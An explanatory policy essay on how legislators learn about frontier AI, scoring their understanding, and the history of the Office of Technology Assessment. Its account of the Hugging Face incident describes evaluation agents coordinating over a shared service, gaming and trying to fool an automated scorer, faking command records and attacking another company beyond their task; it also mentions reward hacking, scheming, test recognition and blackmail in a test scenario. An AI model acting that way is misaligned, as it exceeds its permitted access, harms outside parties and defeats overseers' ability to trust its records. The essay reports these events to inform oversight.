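# How legislatures learn about frontier AI, and whether the learning lasts

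## What legislators need to know about frontier AI, and who tells them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models write software, answer questions in most fields and, when run as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Many legislatures are now trying to write rules for them. In the United States, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In June, two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal framework for frontier models that runs to nearly 270 pages.

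Few of the legislators who vote on such bills have worked on AI. They learn about it from science offices, hearings, cross-party groups, government AI safety institutes, private briefings and the occasional technically trained staff member. Frontier AI is hard to explain by any of these routes because some basic facts about it contradict what most people assume about software.

### Trained, not written

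Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, so if a tax program gives a wrong answer, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. Developers of a frontier model instead start with a very large network of adjustable numbers and have it predict text, nudging the numbers after each error, until it has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Then they refine it. In reinforcement learning, a central method for training agents, the model attempts tasks, an automated scorer marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high marks. Developers increasingly look to the refinement stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

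A trained model consists of billions of numbers. Researchers can partly interpret how these numbers work together, but not well enough to predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Developers can strongly influence a model with written instructions, but they still find out how well the instructions work by running the model and observing what it does.

A scorer also rewards only what it measures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) retells the well-known case of an agent that played a boat-racing game. The agent learned to collect the same targets over and over for points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

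### Misuse risk and alignment risk

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September 2026, titled "Rogue AI", at which senators heard about two quite different dangers. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told them about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker's AI system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default logins. The AI system did what its criminal user wanted, so this is an example of misuse risk, the risk that people use a working AI system to do harm.

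The hearing was mainly about a break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out without any person asking them to. This is an example of alignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, including by deceiving them or escaping their control.

A legislator who confuses misuse with alignment failure will probably draft the wrong remedy. A law can address misuse by requiring developers to refuse dangerous requests, check who their customers are or limit access. Those measures do little about an alignment failure, which can happen without an ill-intentioned user, even on the developer's own computers before anyone outside has used the model.

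Official classifications of AI risks do not always help legislators understand them. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific reference. According to IISD, a policy institute, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, comes under malfunctions, next to invented facts and faulty code. But a system can be very good at its task and still pursue the wrong aim, and greater skill then makes the problem worse. Someone who skims the headings could miss this and take loss of control for a kind of unreliability that will fade as models improve.

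Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as attacking computers. But a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarising the experts' findings, notes that models are learning to recognise tests, which makes testing less reliable. Deceptive behaviour in tests is a related worry. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers already see "scheming", in which models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals.

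Hobbhahn also said that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Such systems would build their own successors, perhaps with less and less human supervision. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban the development of "superintelligent AI", according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

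Experts disagree, sometimes sharply, about how likely loss of control is and how soon any of this might arrive. Some consider it the gravest danger of the technology, while others think it speculative and would rather legislators focused on misuse or on harms already under way. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls loss of control "hypothesized" in its summary of the International AI Safety Report. The report itself describes the overall course of AI as "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The risk from misuse is also uncertain. Inside Privacy reports that the report's experts could not settle how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, since making them also involves practical obstacles.

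In a passage reprinted by barnoldlaw (2026), a legal blog, the experts say that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. So a legislator can understand alignment risk well and still judge it small.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported.

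The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they might go wrong. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading what the agents had done.

OpenAI had been running a capability evaluation called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work without contact with the others. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to obtain a hidden code, which served as proof of success. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had relaxed some of the safeguards it applies to public products.

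Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the codes, so they spent days trying to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, but went ahead anyway.

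The check the agents feared did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI concluded that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

Members of Congress got the outline right quite early. On 10 August, nineteen House members wrote to the Speaker that a model had escaped its test environment, gone undetected for days and attacked another company (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wanted chief executives to testify under oath and independent experts to be heard. Deciding what to ask those witnesses is harder and depends on the background above.

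No programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to the break-in. Asking what the training rewarded, and who was checking, is therefore more useful than asking who wrote the instruction.

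*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) proposes a kill switch, which is useful only once somebody knows that there is something to stop. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and publicly announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell called instead for the federal government to take the lead in testing frontier models. But this incident happened during testing, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did about 95 per cent of the work. A testing law would need to cover how testers contain the models they test, and a law that applies only from public release would not have covered the main model.

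Senator Josh Hawley, who sent OpenAI 16 questions in September, got closer to the weak point. He called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected bad behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what that activity meant, and the evaluations resumed. A legislator needs no technical training to ask why the observation never reached the people who could have stopped the tests, but somebody has to explain the sequence of events first.

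METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs, Liu reports. This is true, but a listener could easily conclude that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. In the cases of transcript tampering that METR examined, the agents' stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small and obvious trials. The faking is still a problem because people rely on the same records to oversee agents, but it is a different finding from a plot against the company.

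A careful questioner would also want to know the limits of the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators had no access to the main model. There was far too much material for them to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. METR discloses all this and says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. According to The Decoder, METR had urged earlier in the summer that investigations of serious incidents should establish how the agents' motives arose from training. That question was outside the scope of this investigation, as was whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. Those two gaps seem the obvious place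 for a committee to start.

People who accept the same facts draw different lessons from them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". A calmer reader would stress that the setting was unusual, with impossible tasks, relaxed safeguards and a test that consisted of hacking.

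### The channels

The main routes by which this information reaches legislators differ in who controls it and how fast it arrives. The entries below are typical, but practice varies between countries.

| Channel | Who supplies the information | Who pays | Who may ask | How long it takes | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary science office | Staff analysts and outside reviewers | The legislature | Usually committees, in some countries any member | Weeks for a short note, a year or more for a full study | Usually |
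| Hearing or committee inquiry | Witnesses whom the committee invites | The legislature | Committee members; the chair sets the agenda | Weeks to months | Usually |
| Cross-party group | Guest speakers and outside organisations | Members' offices or outside sponsors | Members who take part | Days to weeks | Sometimes |
| AI safety institute | Government researchers who test models | The government | Ministers first, legislators mostly by invitation | Weeks to months | In part |
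| Private briefing | Companies, think tanks, campaign groups | Usually whoever gives it | Any office; many offers come unasked | Days | Rarely |
| Technically trained fellow or staff member | The person in the office | The legislature for staff, often outside funders for fellows | The member or committee they work for | Hours | No |

The fastest ways for legislators to learn about frontier AI also leave the least for anyone else to check. A company can brief a legislator's office in the same week as an incident is disclosed, but it will naturally put its own interests first. A public hearing can take much longer. The Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack took place ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hearings can also be one-sided, because a committee hears only the witnesses it invites. *House Subcommittee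 on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they’re not being told".

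### Why Congress needs more knowledge of its own

In Britain, as in most parliamentary systems, the government drafts most of the bills that become law. A minister's department works out the policy, its civil servants consult specialists, and government lawyers write the text. Members of parliament then question, amend and vote on it. The department responsible for AI includes the AI Security Institute, whose researchers test frontier models, so a good deal of technical knowledge is close to the people who would draft a bill.

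The US Congress writes its own laws. Executive agencies offer advice and sometimes draft text, but members don't have to take it, and they often distrust an administration of the other party. Congress's lawyers turn members' instructions into legal language, but members and their staff decide what counts as a frontier model and which tests a developer must run, so their misunderstandings can go straight into the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that aides increasingly arrive with one line of direction: "my boss wants to do something on AI." State legislators, who also write their own bills, face the same problem, generally with fewer staff.

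Members of parliament who get all their facts from ministers cannot tell when the ministers are wrong, so a parliament has good reason to have its own experts. Germany's parliament has them, and it published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995.

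## How to judge a legislator's understanding from the public record

Whether the United States lost much by closing that office, or Germany gains much from having one, depends on what legislators come to understand. Legislators don't take tests on the subject, so outsiders can judge their understanding only from the public record of speeches, questions to witnesses, letters, bills and interviews. Outsiders need a standard for reading that record, and how worried a member sounds is a bad one.

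A legislator's understanding of a risk is accurate if they are right about the mechanism, the evidence and the uncertainty, whatever they conclude about the risk's size. It is durable if they show it again later, unprompted and in a new setting, and revise it when the evidence changes.

### Tests of accuracy

A legislator with an accurate understanding of alignment risk does six things.

1. Separates misuse risk from alignment risk. Representative Brad Sherman does this in Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a web page about his bill. The bill leaves aside AI as "a tool in human hands" and deals with AI that might acquire objectives of its own.
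2. Knows that training produces a model's behaviour and that developers can only partly explain the result.
3. Knows what an evaluation can and cannot show. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous. A clean result proves much less, because the testers may have tried the wrong things or the model may have recognised the test.
4. Reports evidence with its conditions, above all whether something happened in a staged test or in real use. Sherman does badly here. His page mentions models "plotting to murder" but not the circumstances in which they did it.
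5. States how uncertain the matter is and that experts disagree.
6. Proposes a remedy that acts on the mechanism. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey of Congress on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes two members who differ on this. Raja Krishnamoorthi wants a law requiring AGI to be aligned with human values, which demands the result without providing a way to get it. Nathaniel Moran wants to invest in interpretability and control, research on reading a model's internal workings and on keeping it in check.

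A legislator can score well without being afraid. Suppose a member says that models have deceived people in staged tests without being asked to, that training is probably the cause, that researchers disagree about whether it will get worse, and that a clean test result would not settle it. This member would get a nearly perfect score even if they thought the danger was small and wanted to fund research on the training methods but not license anybody.

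In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu, then co-chair of a House task force on AI, was partly sceptical of the case for legislating on frontier models. A POLITICO article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, quotes him as saying that fear of the models was not enough to legislate on. He wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". It was fair to ask how the models might cause harm, but the question does not show that he already knew.

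Representative Dave Min sounded far more alarmed at a House roundtable in 2026. He feared there would be "a revolution on our hands" unless Congress started thinking properly about AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from his office. He may be right, but his remark includes no mechanism and passes none of the six tests.

Most public statements are short and touch on only one or two of these points, so a fair scorer should record omissions separately from errors. The scorer also shouldn't add the results into a single number, because a member who confuses misuse with alignment risk has a bigger problem than one who forgets to mention that experts disagree.

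### Tests of durability

A legislator can repeat a good briefing the same afternoon and forget it by the next session. Four signs suggest that a legislator has retained a point. The legislator repeats it months later, preferably after the news story behind it has faded, and raises it without a witness or interviewer having just mentioned it. The legislator also brings it up in a new setting, such as a debate on the defence budget, and updates it as the facts change.

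Updating can go in either direction. A senator who learned in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating, and who later explains that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, has updated. A senator who becomes less worried because of a good study has also updated.

A legislator's use of new evidence shows that their understanding of an issue has kept up only if the evidence is about that issue. On the podcast Practical AI, Representative Don Beyer described how the administration had recognized, because of Anthropic's new model Mythos, the danger that AI could defeat existing cybersecurity. He was taking in new evidence, but it concerned what an attacker could do with a model, so we can infer little from it about whether his view of alignment risk has kept up.

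### Three statements scored

The LessWrong survey also quotes Representatives Bill Foster, Beyer and Brett Guthrie, and lists all three among the members who take AGI seriously.

Foster, a former particle physicist, said he had become much more worried over five years because of an analogy between the evolution of AI algorithms and that of living organisms. He noted that many of the strategies organisms have evolved are deceptive.

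Foster's analogy with evolution explains how a model could learn to deceive. Evolution keeps whatever helps an organism reproduce, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If deceiving the scorer earns a high score, training can produce deception that no user or programmer wanted. Foster is therefore talking about alignment risk, and he knows roughly where a model's behaviour comes from. The analogy has limits, because developers choose what to reward and can change it, whereas nobody chose what evolution would favour. It is also a reason to look for deception, not evidence that anyone has found it.

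Beyer, who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said Congress could not ignore the possible end of humanity as long as thoughtful people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worried about it. He said that even if the chance were one in a thousand, "one in a 1000 happens".

This is an argument from expected value, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. A one in a thousand chance of killing some eight billion people comes to about eight million expected deaths, and governments spend a lot to prevent far smaller losses. But the same calculation applies to an asteroid or an engineered virus. Beyer's remark conveys uncertainty well but contains nothing specific to AI. A listener couldn't tell from it whether the danger comes from misuse or from the AI system itself. Beyer surely knows more than this, so the score applies only to his statement.

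The survey quotes only a short passage from Guthrie, in which he asked who would win "the war for AI" and called the matter as important as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. The rest is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing on AI*. Guthrie, who chairs the committee, was opening an April 2025 hearing on AI and energy. He had heard Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, speak at the Library of Congress about a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, and had decided that his whole committee should hear the talk. He introduced the line about the US and China with "To sum up what you said", addressing Schmidt, who was there as a witness. In the delivered version, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *US Lawmakers Probe AI's Role in Energy and Climate*, the "war for AI" is part of the same sentence.

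So the quotation is partly a chairman's summary of his witness. The chairman evidently agreed with it, since he said the book had given him a direction for the committee. But the statement mentions neither AGI nor alignment risk.

| Test | Foster | Beyer | Guthrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates misuse from alignment risk | Yes, by implication | No, could be either | Not addressed |
| Knows behaviour is trained and partly opaque | Trained, yes; opaque, not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
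| Knows the limits of evaluations | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Gives evidence with its conditions | Analogy only | Experts' worry only | Not addressed |
| States uncertainty and disagreement | Partly: calls it an analogy, gives no odds | Uncertainty, yes; disagreement only hinted at | Not addressed |
| Remedy acts on the mechanism | None offered | None offered | More energy and light regulation, to beat China |

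One quotation cannot show that a legislator's understanding lasts. Foster's point recurs in an interview summarised in Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*, where he said that language models already show behaviour that "looks like deceptive behavior". That ties the worry to something observed. But anyone would expect the subject to come up in an interview about AI.

### What researchers have measured

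The simplest method is to count mentions of AI. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* found that mentions in the congressional record more than tripled from the 2017–18 Congress to the 2019–20 Congress. Such counts are a useful history of when members began to care about AI, but they give equal weight to a warning, a boast about a local factory and the title of a bill.

The LessWrong survey, published on 16 January 2026, tried to measure attitudes. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every current member's statements on AI, then GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China shaped their views. About 20 members took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

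The survey cost a few hundred dollars, and its author acknowledges its weaknesses. The scores are noisy, the author wrote much of the code with AI and didn't check it closely, and at least one quotation contained a small error. No human coders scored the same members for comparison. More seriously, *What Washington Says About AGI* includes 21 members in its headline number but describes seven of them, including Guthrie, as concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China. A member can want to win that race without knowing what alignment risk is. The survey also predates the Hugging Face incident by six months, so more members probably take the subject seriously now.

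NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published later in 2026, classed 256 members as critical, positive or mixed based on their statements and bills. Its reporter then wrote to every member to ask whether the label was right. Nearly 70 per cent of Republicans were classed as positive and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats as critical, whereas the LessWrong survey had found no obvious partisan split in who takes AGI seriously. The two results are compatible, since a party can settle its attitude to AI companies without its members knowing much about the technology.

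After staff of Democratic members objected to the word "critical", the NOTUS reporter moved a dozen members out of that category. Min was one of them, and his earlier talk of a revolution was replaced by a statement that praised "tremendous innovation" and mentioned safety concerns and effects on workers. The new statement may be closer to his real view, but it is certainly closer to what his office wanted in a database.

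*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on state legislatures. It found 31 states with committees set up to study AI, 18 of which had published reports, and recorded every risk those reports mentioned, however briefly. It then compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm come up in 57 per cent of the research documents, compared with 13 per cent of the committee reports according to the paper's text, or 16 per cent according to its table. The table is probably right, because three reports out of 18 is 16.7 per cent and no whole number of reports gives 13.

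Alignment risk, the risk that AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, appears in 48 per cent of the research documents and in none of the committee reports. Half the committee reports mention that AI systems are hard to interpret, compared with a third of the research documents. Many committees had therefore learned one of the facts behind alignment risk, but they connected it to biased decisions and excessive trust in machines.

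The comparison is lopsided, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents are in the repository because they classify AI risks, so they naturally mention more of them. Most of the committee reports date from 2023 to 2025, and governors, not legislatures, set up some of the committees. The paper also twice attributes recommendations to Alaska, which it lists as having no AI committee, though Arkansas, which it abbreviates as AK, does have one. None of this explains a count of zero very well. The choice of witnesses might, since 19 of the 35 outside participants in New Jersey came from industry. But the count doesn't show whether a committee had never heard of alignment risk or had heard about it and was unconvinced.

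The most careful measurement, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers what legislators say about AI and work, not alignment risk. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search picked out 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model, which was not given the speaker's party, identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model agreed with a human coder about relevance on 97.8 per cent of 538 speeches. A second person agreed with the model on 85.8 per cent of 190 deliberately difficult speeches.

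The keywords picked out 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Speakers who proposed a response to AI's effects on work mostly wanted to encourage and invest in the technology (55.2 per cent of responses), and hardly ever to compensate people who lose by it (2.3 per cent). Even in 2026, only about a third of the AI speeches concerned work, and Chueri and Törnberg did not code what the others were about. Researchers could use the same method to apply the six accuracy tests to those speeches, but it would be harder because the human coders would need to know the subject. The collection also leaves out committee hearings, where much of the detailed discussion takes place.

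### What is missing from the record

All these measurements assume that legislators' words reflect their thoughts. But staff have long written speeches and questions for members, lobbyists and campaign groups send staff suggestions, and transcripts don't record who wrote a question.

Some of the writing now comes from chatbots. In the summer of 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment summary that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them. House guidance forbids staff from letting AI finalise legislation or giving it constituents' data, but most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules.

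Estimates of how much AI-written text reaches the record depend on detection software, which makes mistakes. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, ran 21,388 floor remarks through a detector that his own company sells. The detector classed 8.4 per cent of remarks from 2025 as likely AI, and 12.2 per cent of those from 2026 up to mid-August. He gives no error rate for these remarks.

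In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) checked for false alarms by running their detector on texts from before ChatGPT. In Sweden it flagged 0.03 per cent of members' motions from the 2021–22 session and 6.5 per cent of those from 2025–26. In Britain it flagged 0.13 per cent of written statements from 2021 and 2.1 per cent of those from early 2026. When one suspicious paragraph was enough to flag a text, the British figure for 2026 was 15.5 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.4 per cent. No text in either country disclosed the use of AI. The British result is weak evidence about ordinary members, because written statements come mainly from ministers and their departments.

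The tools may also change what members say. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found that AI-written text was more socially progressive within both parties, even after allowing for the member's own ideology. He used Claude to score the ideology, so the finding needs checking by other means. If it holds, the tools could also change what members say about AI, and the companies that make them are the ones members are supposed to regulate.

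A chatbot can easily write a paragraph that passes all six accuracy tests, so a prepared speech is now weak evidence of what its speaker knows. A follow-up question that depends on the witness's last answer is much better evidence. Lasting understanding is also easier to fake than it was. In the same article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Democratic staff member says his office has been exploring how to feed his boss's past statements to an AI tool so that it can write in the member's voice. The tool could then repeat a point from those statements for years, even if the member had forgotten it.

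Second-hand accounts lose details that matter for scoring. *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that in June 2025 Representative Neal Dunn asked witnesses about an Anthropic paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" in a test scenario. The phrase "in a test scenario" is outside the quotation marks, so only the transcript can settle whether Dunn said it. He passed the test on reporting evidence with its conditions if he did, but may not have if the person summarising him added it.

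The public record also leaves out what members learn in private. A member who hears about a dangerous capability in a classified briefing may know a great deal but be unable to repeat it, and so will look the same in the record as a colleague who has never thought about AI.

Silence can also mean that a member had no occasion to speak. The official transcript of the hearing where Dunn asked his question lists 16 of the House's 435 members as present (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Three of them, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Jill Tokuda, are among the 21 names on the LessWrong list, and the survey notes that its verdict on Tokuda rests on very few public statements. Some of the 151 members with no substantial quotations might have asked equally good questions if they had sat on that committee.

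## The US Office of Technology Assessment and attempts to restore it

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members were getting scientific advice from people with a stake in the decision. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In the 1972 debate Representative Chuck Mosher said members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies. Both complaints appear in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions.

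The office produced technology assessments, which are structured studies for decision-makers of a technology's capabilities, its likely effects and the policy options. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it still legally exists.

### From request to report

Assessments usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The office's board could also start one, as could its director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not.

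The request went to the Technology Assessment Board for approval. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. When all twelve legislators voted, a majority required votes from both parties.

Staff then set up an advisory panel for the study. Panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, according to *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists essay by Erica Goldman, who had gone through the office's archive to prepare a briefing for congressional staff. Outside contractors did much of the analysis and helped define the question, which sometimes changed as they worked. That made costs hard to predict, and in 1979 senators questioned the office about overruns.

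Outside reviewers checked the draft. The final report set out options with their advantages and drawbacks but recommended none of them. The office delivered it to the committee that had requested it, and could publish it unless national security or a few other exceptions applied.

Congress capped the staff at 143, not counting contractors, for most of the office's last decade. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on the office's board, told the Senate in 1995 that 58 per cent of the staff had doctorates (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). The budget reached $21.3 million in the 1995 financial year, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices.

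The office produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, or about 34 a year. Dividing its 1995 budget by that average gives roughly $600,000 per publication. This figure is crude because the 750 publications include background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, which cost more. A full assessment reportedly took 18 months to two years, but the Congressional Research Service found no systematic data on this.

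### What Congress did with the reports

Supporters credit the office with shaping laws on energy, health, the environment and defence, but much of the praise comes from people who ran it. Representative Morris Udall was chair of its board when he told a Senate subcommittee in 1979 that the office was on "a decisive and effective course". Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee, passed on complaints from colleagues that most of the studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse.

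*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) mentions polygraph accuracy as one of the office's subjects, and that study is among the easier ones to trace into law. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to give lie-detector tests to many more government employees, and the House Government Operations Committee asked the office whether the tests worked. The office's review of the research found some evidence that polygraphs beat chance in investigations of specific crimes, but very little to support their use for general screening. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants.

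The law matches the finding, but that is fairly weak evidence of influence. Labour unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for a ban, and the five years between the study and the law left time for other influences. The law also exempted government employers, whose plans had prompted the study. The study probably gave opponents of the tests a respectable source to cite, but it is much harder to show that it changed anyone's vote.

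A paper on missile defence had a more visible effect, mainly on the office itself. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defence, wrote a background paper for the office on weapons that would shoot down missiles with directed energy. President Reagan had made missile defence a signature project, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned its accuracy. The office's director, John Gibbons, had three analysts review it. They told him not to withdraw it, and the office did not.

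The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three reviewers were already unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused at least one part of the office of putting politics ahead of analysis, but in the same paper it praised the office's independence and found its quality control as careful as that of its sister agencies. The Federation of American Scientists sees the refusal to withdraw as the test that earned the office its reputation, and notes that a 1988 Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player". In April 1988, however, Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the office's missile defence work was "both pernicious and distorted".

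### The 1985 study of artificial intelligence

The office assessed AI at least once, in *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a 342-page report. The House committees on Science and Technology and on Energy and Commerce had asked about the state of American research. The chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* examined AI alongside computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. Other parts covered the supply of trained people and rival programmes abroad, such as Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project.

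The committees were therefore asking whether the United States would stay ahead, roughly the question Representative Guthrie asked 40 years later. They had little reason to ask about alignment risk. AI in 1985 consisted largely of handwritten rules, so when a system misbehaved, someone could usually find the rule responsible. Even a legislator who learned about AI well then would have had to relearn the most important part once developers switched from writing rules to training systems on data.

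### Why Congress closed it

In January 1995 Republicans took control of both houses for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that funded Congress, called the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment "legislative rightsizing", but he also said the office had done a good job.

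Saving money is a weak explanation for the decision, because the office cost less than one per cent of what Congress spent on itself, according to Duffany. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, offered a compromise amendment that would have cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs, reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved what remained into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the transfer because it expected the move to damage the research service. Accounts differ on whether the House adopted Houghton's amendment, but the final act did not include it.

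Packard's main argument to the House was that the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office) and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the auditor employed accountants, not scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' questions. The engineer Jon Peha later added that the academies usually try to agree on a recommendation, whereas many members want to see the options and decide for themselves.

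Later events support Inouye. Congress briefly asked the academies for more studies, then returned to its old level of requests. The auditor began technology assessments only in 2002, as a pilot, and had completed 16 by the end of 2019, fewer than one a year. If other agencies had already been doing this work in 1995, Congress would not have had to rebuild it from almost nothing.

The complaint that the office was slow has more merit. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Defenders point out that the staff also testified, wrote memos and briefed committees. Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. Walker had already granted that a late report could have intellectual value, but did not think this was what Congress had paid for.

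Accusations of bias date from the 1970s. By 1977 a columnist in the *New York Times* had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of trying to run the office himself, and board members had placed their own aides there. The board later stopped choosing staff and panels. Critics went on to cite the missile defence paper as evidence of bias. Holt answered that the technology plainly wouldn't work as claimed and that the office had said so.

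The office's rules were part of the problem. Its board was split evenly between the parties, but most requests for studies came from committee chairs, who belong to the majority party. Democrats controlled the House until the office's final year, so even fair studies would mostly have answered Democrats' questions. Peha thinks it unsurprising that Republicans suspected bias, and argues that such an office has to be useful to the minority party too.

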